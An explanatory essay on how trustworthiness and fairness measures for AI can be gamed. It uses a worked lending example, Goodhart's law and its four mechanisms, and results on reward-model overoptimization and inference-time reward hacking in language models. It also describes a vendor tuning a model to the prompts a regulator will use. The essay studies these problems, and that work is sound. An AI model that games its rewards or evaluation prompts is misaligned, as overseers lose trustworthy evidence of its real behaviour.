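# Gaming trustworthiness measures for AI, and balancing fairness with accuracy

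## What do trustworthiness measures for AI measure?

In policy and research, "trustworthy AI" commonly means AI systems that people have good reason to rely on because they are safe, fair, accurate, careful with private data and open to inspection. A trustworthiness measure is a number meant to show how far a system has one of these properties. A bank might report the difference between its credit model's approval rates for men and women. The developer of a language model might report the percentage of dangerous requests that the model refuses. Developers use such numbers to decide what to build, and regulators use them to decide what to permit. Anyone who depends on these decisions then has a reason to improve the number in the easiest way, which may leave the property itself unchanged. Gaming means improving a score without a matching improvement in the property, whether or not anyone intends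 it.

Lists of trust properties differ, though less than one might expect. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that the main governance frameworks either drew on or heavily overlapped with seven principles that an expert group advising the European Commission published in 2019:

- human control over what the system decides
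- reliability and resistance to attack
- protection of personal data
- decisions that people can trace and understand
- fair treatment, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability, including audits and redress

The EU's AI Act builds on the same work and requires makers of high-risk systems to document their metrics and thresholds for accuracy and robustness, along with potential discriminatory impacts. However, McCormack and Bendechache found well-developed quantitative criteria only for fairness, and just starting points for the other six principles. This is one reason so many of the field's worked examples are about fairness.

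The word "trustworthiness" is also ambiguous. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, showed that some researchers use it for an attribute of the system and others for a user's impression of the system. The two can differ, since people over-trust bad systems and under-trust good ones. The measures below concern the attribute.

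### A property and its proxy

Nobody can measure fairness or safety directly, so somebody has to choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe this process with terms from the social sciences. They call the property a construct, and the step from construct to number its operationalization. Every operationalization rests on assumptions, and they complain that computer scientists tend to forget this step and treat the number as if it were the property.

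Measurement can go wrong even for height, which is about as easy to measure as anything. If someone measures a person many times with a ruler, the errors are random and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging any number of these self-reports therefore gives the wrong answer, and the size of the error differs by sex. A construct like socioeconomic status has no true value to check a measurement against. Income is the obvious proxy, but it ranks an artist with a large fortune and small earnings too low.

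The standard example in AI comes from American healthcare. Hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest care needs. Many of the models they used predicted future care costs instead, on the assumption that needs and costs go together. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest.

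A measure is unreliable if it gives different results when nothing has changed. For example, a model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure lacks construct validity if it tracks something other than the property it is meant to measure. Reliability is easier to check, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to cover.

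For language models, the proxy is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as a proxy of a proxy, because researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. Of the benchmarks it reviews, 68% test only isolated, single-turn exchanges, which is not how people use these systems where safety matters most. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores depend on the test protocol and are not intrinsic properties of a model. Validity held up for concrete categories of harm but failed substantially for normative and contextual ones.

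BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that stereotypes men will answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on BBQ accuracy follow rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations were frequently near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not call the benchmarks badly made, since "bias" may cover several different things that each deserve their own test. That is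 a fair defence, but a buyer who sees one figure labelled "bias" cannot tell which of those things it measures.

### The main fairness measures in one lending example

Fairness measures look more solid, because they come with exact formulas. An invented lending case shows what the formulas do.

A bank uses a model to decide on loan applications from two groups, A and B, with 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 600 applicants would repay and 400 would default. In group B, 400 would repay and 600 would default. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome the model is meant to predict. Here that outcome is repayment, so the base rates are 60% for A and 40% for B. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so it makes mistakes at the same rate in each.

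| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, rejected (false negatives) | 120 | 80 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 80 | 120 |
| Would default, rejected (true negatives) | 320 | 480 |
| All approvals | 560 | 440 |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |

Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default, Ŷ = 1 for an approval, and G for the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) then means the share of approvals among those who would repay. Four rates describe how the model treats any one group:

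- **True positive rate**, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1): the share of repayers whom the model approves. It is 480/600 in group A and 320/400 in group B, 80% in both.
- **False positive rate**, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0): the share of defaulters whom the model approves. It is 80/400 and 120/600, 20% in both.
- **Selection rate**, P(Ŷ = 1): the share of the whole group that receives the favourable decision, 56% in group A and 44% in group B.
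- **Positive predictive value**, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1): the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. It is 480/560, or 85.7%, in group A and 320/440, or 72.7%, in group B.

A fairness measure compares one or more of these rates across groups. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) gives the formulas for two of the most common measures, demographic parity and equalized odds.

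*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank's model fails, with a selection rate of 56% for one group and 44% for group B. Practitioners often express this comparison as an *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Group B's impact ratio is 0.44/0.56, or 0.786.

*Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

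P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The model passes exactly.

*Predictive parity* requires that a favourable prediction be correct equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The model fails, with 85.7% for one group and 72.7% for the other. Some developers check for equal accuracy instead, and the model passes that test again, since 80% of its decisions are correct in each group.

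The same model, on the same 2,000 people, therefore passes two fairness tests and fails two. A creditworthy applicant has the same chance of a loan in either group. The bank's loan officers see that 27.3% of approved borrowers in group B default, compared with 14.3% in group A. A campaigner for group B sees that the group gets 120 fewer loans. All three descriptions are true, and they differ because the groups have different base rates. When base rates differ, no realistic model can satisfy all of these measures together, as a proof discussed later shows. Choosing among them means taking a view on who deserves what. Weerts and colleagues interpret demographic parity as implying that the groups are on average equally deserving of a loan whatever their repayment prospects, and equalized odds as implying this only for people with the same prospects. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that disputes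 over fairness formulas are mostly disputes about values, and that people should conduct them as such.

The impact ratio has had the most legal weight of these numbers, through the US *four-fifths rule*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. The rule covered employment and did not bind lenders, but by the same calculation the bank's model, at 0.786, would fall just short. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law on job discrimination, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact might apply to selection tools that use AI. In December 2026, however, the agency approved a final rule that rescinds the guidelines on selection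 procedures and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that, even without the threshold, employers remain liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices with a disparate impact.

In the example, changing a few decisions is enough to move the ratio. Eight more approvals in group B would raise it to exactly 0.8, and so would ten fewer in group A. The formula doesn't include Y, so the ratio would be the same whichever eight people in group B were approved. All eight could be people who will default, and Weerts and colleagues count a loan to such a person as a harm.

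A second oddity is that a perfect model would do worse on the impact ratio. If the bank could foresee every repayment, it would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. Accuracy would be 100%, and equalized odds and predictive parity would both hold, but the impact ratio would drop to 0.667.

Last, a real bank learns whether the 1,000 people it approved repaid, but not whether the 1,000 it rejected would have. It can therefore calculate the impact ratio from its own files, and predictive parity after about a year, but for equalized odds it has to estimate half of the outcomes. The outcomes it does record are also proxies. Weerts and colleagues give the example of clerks who are more lenient about repayment deadlines for men than for women. The files then show more late payments by women, so the base rates are wrong before anyone computes a fairness measure.

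### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had reliably moved with it. In most cases, the relationship then broke down (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart generalized that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American social scientist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since about 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

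The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Read literally, this means that a target carries no information, which is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, since he described only a tendency. The defensible claim is the weaker one, that a measure tends to become less informative once it is a target. How much less, and by what mechanism, varies from case to case. Machine learning is especially exposed to this problem because training a model already consists of adjusting it until a chosen number improves. Thomas and Uminsky observe that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition.

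### Poor proxies, spoiled proxies and cheating

People cite Goodhart's law for almost any number that misleads, and this runs together three different troubles.

Some proxies are poor from the start. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, rather than everyone who had suffered one, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of healthcare. Nobody was trying to raise a score, so Goodhart's law does not explain the result. Nor does it explain why care costs are a poor proxy for care needs.

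Other proxies are decent until they become targets. Waiting time is a reasonable sign of how well an emergency department works. In the 2000s the English health service set hospitals strict targets for it, and some of them responded by cancelling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, leaving patients to queue in ambulances, and moving stretchers into hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said that they had been. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the targets made short recorded waits a less reliable sign that a department was working well.

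Cheating means falsifying the number itself. When US states began to judge teachers mainly by their pupils' test results, teachers and principals in Georgia, Texas and several other states altered the scores. This also hurt honest teachers, because a class that arrived with inflated scores and then scored normally appeared to have got worse under its new teacher.

Poor proxies, proxies spoiled by pressure and falsified scores are not sharply separate problems. The American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products per customer as a sign of lasting customer relationships and pressed its staff hard to raise it. The result was fraud, with 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts that customers had never agreed to. Still, evaluators can usually tell the three problems apart. A poor proxy is misleading from the start. A proxy spoiled by pressure becomes less informative once it is a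 target, so evaluators need data from before and after that change. A falsified score changes when someone independent repeats the measurement.

The lending example can go wrong in each of these ways. If lenient clerks have distorted the repayment records, the bank has a poor proxy, and better data would help. If the bank approves eight arbitrary applicants from group B to reach 0.8, its figures are all correct, but the ratio no longer measures well how the bank treats that group. If it deletes 18 rejected group B applicants from the file, the ratio also reaches 0.8, and the remedy is an audit. The arbitrary approvals and the deletions are gaming in the sense used here. The distorted records are not, but they make gaming harder to notice because there was never an accurate measurement to compare with.

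The choice of diagnosis affects policy, as the EEOC's other decision of December 2026 shows. The agency also voted 2-1 to drop a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workforce. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, made what amounts to a Goodhart argument. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports her saying that employers who know that disparities attract scrutiny "have an incentive to 'quote unquote' manage those numbers", and that this pressure pushes them towards illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who dissented, replied that the reports had helped the agency tell isolated complaints from patterns. Her example was a waste company accused of routinely turning away qualified women as drivers, whose reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years.

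The incentive Lucas describes is real, but it isn't by itself evidence that employers managed the numbers or that the reports stopped being informative. The waste company's reports plainly remained informative. Goodhart's law predicts that a measure becomes less informative when it is used as a target, but abolishing it would also discard the information it still provides. Justifying abolition requires showing that the pressure itself does harm, as Lucas alleges, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of what the measure can still detect.

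## Why does optimising a measure make it less informative?

How much information a measure loses when it becomes a target depends on where its error comes from and how hard people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant first described them in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using the link between height and basketball skill, an example that is still the easiest way to tell them apart.

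### Four mechanisms

Selecting for a high score also selects for any error that happened to raise it. This is the *regressional* mechanism. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse. Suppose a bank trains fifty credit models, tests each on a few hundred past applicants, and keeps the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between two groups. That gap is small partly because of luck in the sample, so it will probably widen on new applicants. A developer who tests many versions in private and publishes the best score benefits from the same luck. Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect occurs with every inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four mechanisms, because the top scorer is still the best choice available.

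In the *extremal* mechanism, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the far end. Height can be an advantage in sport, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Among ordinary chatbots, a higher refusal rate on dangerous requests may well go with greater safety, but a model that refuses everything scores 100% and won't tell a parent what to do about a swallowed battery. A theorem discussed later gives conditions under which optimising a measure that omits something people value does unlimited damage. Sometimes the assumed rule was always too simple, and looked right only because nobody had data from outside a narrow range. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the extremal mechanism to extrapolation and the regressional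 one to interpolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to foresee because the change is sharp.

In the *causal* mechanism, a measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Basketball players are tall, for example, but taking up basketball does not make a person grow. Garrabrant's post had no good AI example, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives one from a production system that identifies defects and explains its findings. One change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The eight arbitrary loan approvals in the earlier lending example are also a case of this mechanism, of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant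 call metric manipulation. The problem cannot arise when someone only chooses among existing systems without altering them.

The *adversarial* mechanism involves other people with aims of their own, such as aspiring professionals who lie about their height. A vendor that knows which prompts a regulator will use can train its model to behave well on those prompts without improving its behaviour on others. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which the other party already had a conflicting aim from "cobra effects", in which the regulator's reward creates the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, an AI company that paid its engineers for each safety flaw they found would give them a reason to create flaws.

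*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that the regressional effect doesn't belong on the list, because it is just the irreducible error of any imperfect measure and Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The mathematics gives this objection some support.

### What a high score is worth

The simplest model treats the measure as the goal plus an error:

M = G + error

From here on, G stands for the goal rather than an applicant's group. For a trust measure, G might be how truthful a language model really is and M its score on a truthfulness benchmark, both measured in points above the average model.

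Suppose that G and the error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the goal one should then expect behind a score of m:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the goal and the error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a model that scores 10 points above average has an expected true lead of only 5. That is still more than the expected lead of 4 for a model that scores 8 points above average, and stronger selection doesn't reverse that order. The fraction equals the square of the correlation between measure and goal, so with a correlation of 0.9, only about a fifth of a high scorer's lead is error.

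A buyer can pick the winner with one measure, then score it again with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's, to get an estimate that is not inflated by the selection. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set test data aside.

### Heavy-tailed error

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, as with wealth but not height. Suppose most models' truthfulness scores are off by a point or two, but a few models gain thirty points by giving answers the grader favours. The errors then have something like a heavy tail, and those few models will fill the top of the ranking.

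El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the case where the error is independent of the goal. With normal error, they found only a very weak form of the law, in which the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The effect is stronger when the goal can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As the selection threshold rises, the expected value of the goal first improves, then declines, and eventually returns to what it would be without selection. This happens because a perfect option scores only 1 point higher than a worthless one with the same error, which helps at moderate thresholds but hardly matters once only a huge error can reach the threshold.

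Once raising the bar starts to lower the expected goal, a higher score among the options that clear it is evidence of a worse option. This happens because, with power-law error, the larger the error an option needs to clear the bar, the further it overshoots on average. For example, suppose the error's probability density falls as x^−3.5 and the bar is 2. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, worthless options (G = 0) that clear the bar score 3.33 on average, while perfect ones (G = 1) score 2.67. The shortlist as a whole is still no worse on average than a random draw, because independent error can cancel the benefit of selection but cannot reverse it.

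The effect of hard selection depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1, and hard selection works very well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than about the top half. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few trust measures are close to that accurate. But the rule is too strict as general advice. In the same paper's example where both goal and error have power-law tails, the rule predicts harm near the top 1 in 256, but harm appeared only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

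### Error that depends on the goal

So far the error has had nothing to do with the goal, which is often unrealistic. A model that bluffs is less truthful than others and, if graders like confidence, also overrated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify outcomes by what happens as the bar rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of measure and goal above the bar | Expected goal |
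|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | any | stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | any | falls to its minimum |

Under these definitions, the independent normal case is benign. The independent power-law case is weak, although the 2024 paper called it strong because of the negative correlation.

If goal and error are jointly normal, dependence between them changes little. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance, which is negative when worse options tend to get more positive errors. Among options that clear a high bar m on the measure, the expected goal is roughly m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive, so selection raises the expected goal. Without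 that assumption a + c can be negative, and selection then lowers the expected goal. But a + c is also the covariance between measure and goal, so such a measure was negatively correlated with the goal even before anyone optimised it.

When errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on the goal, harder selection can lower the expected goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which worse options tend to get larger errors, and the expected goal falls to its minimum. A somewhat lighter tail makes it fall faster, because the largest errors then go only to the very worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found a case in which the goal has no minimum and harder selection makes its expected value infinitely bad, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Both cases are constructed, so they prove that this can happen but don't show how often it does.

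Dependence can do damage in much simpler settings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a hypothetical language model with three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
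| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, the reward looks like a good measure because its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88. In best-of-n sampling, the model drafts several answers and sends the user the one with the highest reward. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one draft and rises to 0.84 with four, because answer 1 is usually chosen over answer 2. With a hundred drafts it drops to 0.47, because answer 3 almost always appears and has the highest reward.

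### The reward-model experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the same rise and fall in real language models. Developers commonly train chatbots to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Checking the results against real human preferences would have taken too many human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy. They used best-of-n sampling in some runs and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, in others. The gold model then scored the answers.

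The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

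Here α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit shrinks. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but did not exploit the proxy more. A penalty on moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping optimisation earlier.

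Gao and colleagues attributed the initial shortfall, which α captures, to the regressional mechanism, and the later decline mostly to the extremal one. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They expected no adversarial effects because their GPT-3 family models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems, and today's systems are far more capable. The experiment also left out any gap between what people choose and what they want, since the gold model's score was the goal by definition.

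### What later work confirmed and changed

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

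In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward explain the decline. They had open reward models score tens of thousands of texts and found mostly light-tailed distributions, with one ambiguous case. If the errors were light-tailed and also independent of the goal, the gold score should have kept rising. They therefore suspect that the errors are not independent, and that the answers a proxy overrates most tend to be bad ones. They could not rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. That would be worse, because they also proved that under heavy-tailed error a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely changing from the original and being no better than it.

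True quality does not always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns under best-of-n sampling and similar methods. Quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The list may be incomplete, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a rise, a fall and a second rise in simulations with another heavy-tailed error, though they had doubts about the numerical reliability.

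In the newest follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the amount of data, training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. How far one can safely optimise a measure therefore depends on how much evidence went into it, but each additional comparison helps less. In the pure form of the law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40%. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The gold standard was again a model, and nobody has yet tested the new law with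 human preferences.

### When the law has little force

Light-tailed error does little harm when it is independent of the goal, as the normal case showed, but it can do harm when it depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe what amounts to an evaluator that is exactly right about very good and very bad options but erratic about middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level and have light tails, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling options that it happened to overrate.

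Optimising a flawed measure can still help if the pressure is weak. The three-answer reward, for example, did more good than harm at four drafts. Khalaf and colleagues call the best stopping point the hacking threshold and offer an algorithm for finding it, but the algorithm needs some data on true quality. Someone must therefore take a better measurement at least occasionally, and a regulator who has only the proxy cannot tell whether the industry has passed the threshold.

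Wahi points out that if a benchmark overrates every system by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so choosing the top scorer is as safe as if the benchmark were exact. But when a measure is used for training, some errors that preserve the ranking still slow the model's learning, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026).

Finally, the measure may itself be the goal. If a legislature wants women to hold half the seats on company boards for its own sake, the share of seats is not a proxy. A company can still falsify the count, but it cannot raise the true share without delivering what the legislature wants. In lending, equal selection rates are the goal for a campaigner who wants group B to get an equal share of the loans, but only a proxy for one who wants the bank to stop turning away creditworthy people in group B. The bank can equalise the rates by lending to people in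 that group who are not creditworthy.

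## Does a fairness measure still show fairness once a system is built to satisfy it?

Once a system is built to satisfy a fairness measure, the measure alone no longer shows that the system is fair. A bank that has to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 can do so in ways that affect its customers very differently but produce the same ratio. The bank in the lending example starts at 0.786.

To close the gap, the lender can approve eight more people in group B at random. Of the 560 people it rejected in that group, 480 would default, so about seven of the eight new borrowers would default. It can instead reject ten people in group A whom it had approved, but about nine of them would have repaid, and no more people in group B would get loans. Or it can predict better, for example by collecting rent records and using them to identify eight of the 80 creditworthy people in group B it had been turning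 away.

| What the bank changes | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Impact ratio | Expected correct decisions, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 560 | 440 | 0.786 | 1,600 |
| Approves 8 more in B at random | 560 | 448 | 0.80 | 1,594 |
| Rejects 10 approved applicants in A at random | 550 | 440 | 0.80 | 1,593 |
| Finds 8 creditworthy applicants in B | 560 | 448 | 0.80 | 1,608 |

Better prediction doesn't always raise the ratio, as the perfect model showed. If the rent records also revealed that eight of the approved applicants in group B would default, the ratio would return to 0.786.

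### Why fairness measures may be especially exposed

Weerts and colleagues argue that developers who build a fairness measure into a model are assuming an exception to Goodhart's law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers usually treat fairness as a constraint. An algorithm looks for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays below some limit.
2. The measure only compares group statistics. Whether a distribution of loans or treatments is fair also depends on why the groups differ, and on what a decision does to the person who receives it.
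3. The measure therefore matches a fair outcome only under particular moral and empirical assumptions.
4. The algorithm has no information about those assumptions. Among the models that satisfy the constraint, it picks the most accurate.
5. So a model can satisfy the constraint without producing the fair distribution that motivated it, and it can harm the people it should protect.

Weerts and colleagues spell out the assumptions by extending a framework by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi for identifying the stage at which an inequality arises. In that framework, people have some potential, develop actual characteristics, appear in records that measure those characteristics, and then receive a decision. Weerts and colleagues add a stage for the benefit or harm that follows.

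| Source of the inequality | Example | Measure that may fit | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances | Talented students get poor grades because they lack access to good schools | Demographic parity | The groups have equal potential, and a favourable decision benefits anyone who gets it |
| Biased records | Managers give one group lower appraisals for equally good work | Demographic parity | The groups' true base rates are equal |
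| A model that works worse for one group | Health indicators reveal a disease in women but are much less useful in men | Equalized odds | The records are accurate and base rates are equal |
| Unequal stakes | A wrongful refusal hurts more if other lenders tend to refuse the same person | Neither in general | It depends on how much each outcome matters to each group |

If unjust circumstances explain the different base rates, equalized odds may suit lending better than demographic parity, because loans don't benefit everyone who gets them. In medicine, demographic parity could be dangerous. Suppose one group has a higher risk of a deadly disease because its neighbourhoods have little affordable healthy food. Demographic parity would require doctors to diagnose fewer people in that group, and some of those people would lose preventive treatment for an illness that the injustice had caused.

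Much of this criticism is about poor proxies. Goodhart's law applies only to the point that the algorithm can meet the constraint by any means. Weerts and colleagues also don't compare fairness measures with measures of accuracy or safety, so they haven't really shown that fairness measures are *especially* vulnerable. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives a better reason to think they are. Parity requires equal rates across groups but doesn't set the rate. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving the same share of applicants in both groups, whether that share is everyone, no one or anything in between. The share then depends on whatever else the developer is maximising.

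### What separate cut-offs can repair

Weerts and colleagues apply their argument to a well-known method that Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016. The method leaves the trained model unchanged and turns its scores into decisions using a separate cut-off for each group. Where that is not enough to equalise both error rates, it sets two cut-offs for a group and decides at random which applicants scoring between them to accept.

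Setting a lower cut-off for one group can work well if biased managers have taken roughly the same number of points off everyone in that group, because it gives the points back. It works badly when the missing information is about individuals. For example, some diseases are harder to detect in one group because its members more often lack symptoms. A lower cut-off then leads to more treatment and more side effects in that group, but doctors still have no evidence about who needs treatment.

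The method does worst when the model predicts less well for one group. Moving a cut-off trades one kind of error for another and cannot make the scores more informative. Suppose that, with false positive rates of 20% in both groups, the model correctly identifies 90% of the repayers in group A and only 80% in group B. The lottery can equalise these rates by lowering group A's rate to 80%. But two applicants with identical files may then get different decisions, and the method doesn't limit how many people are subject to the lottery.

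Weerts and colleagues allow an exception for scarce goods. If a company can hold only twenty interviews, turning down someone from the advantaged group opens a place for someone else. The exception does not cover diagnoses, because withholding one from a patient does not help another.

### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers could first move some of the Black patients about whom the system is least certain from "low risk" to "high risk". This lowers accuracy somewhat but catches more cancers. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms, and a gap would remain. The developers could close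 it by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but more cancers would then go undetected and no Black patient would be better off.

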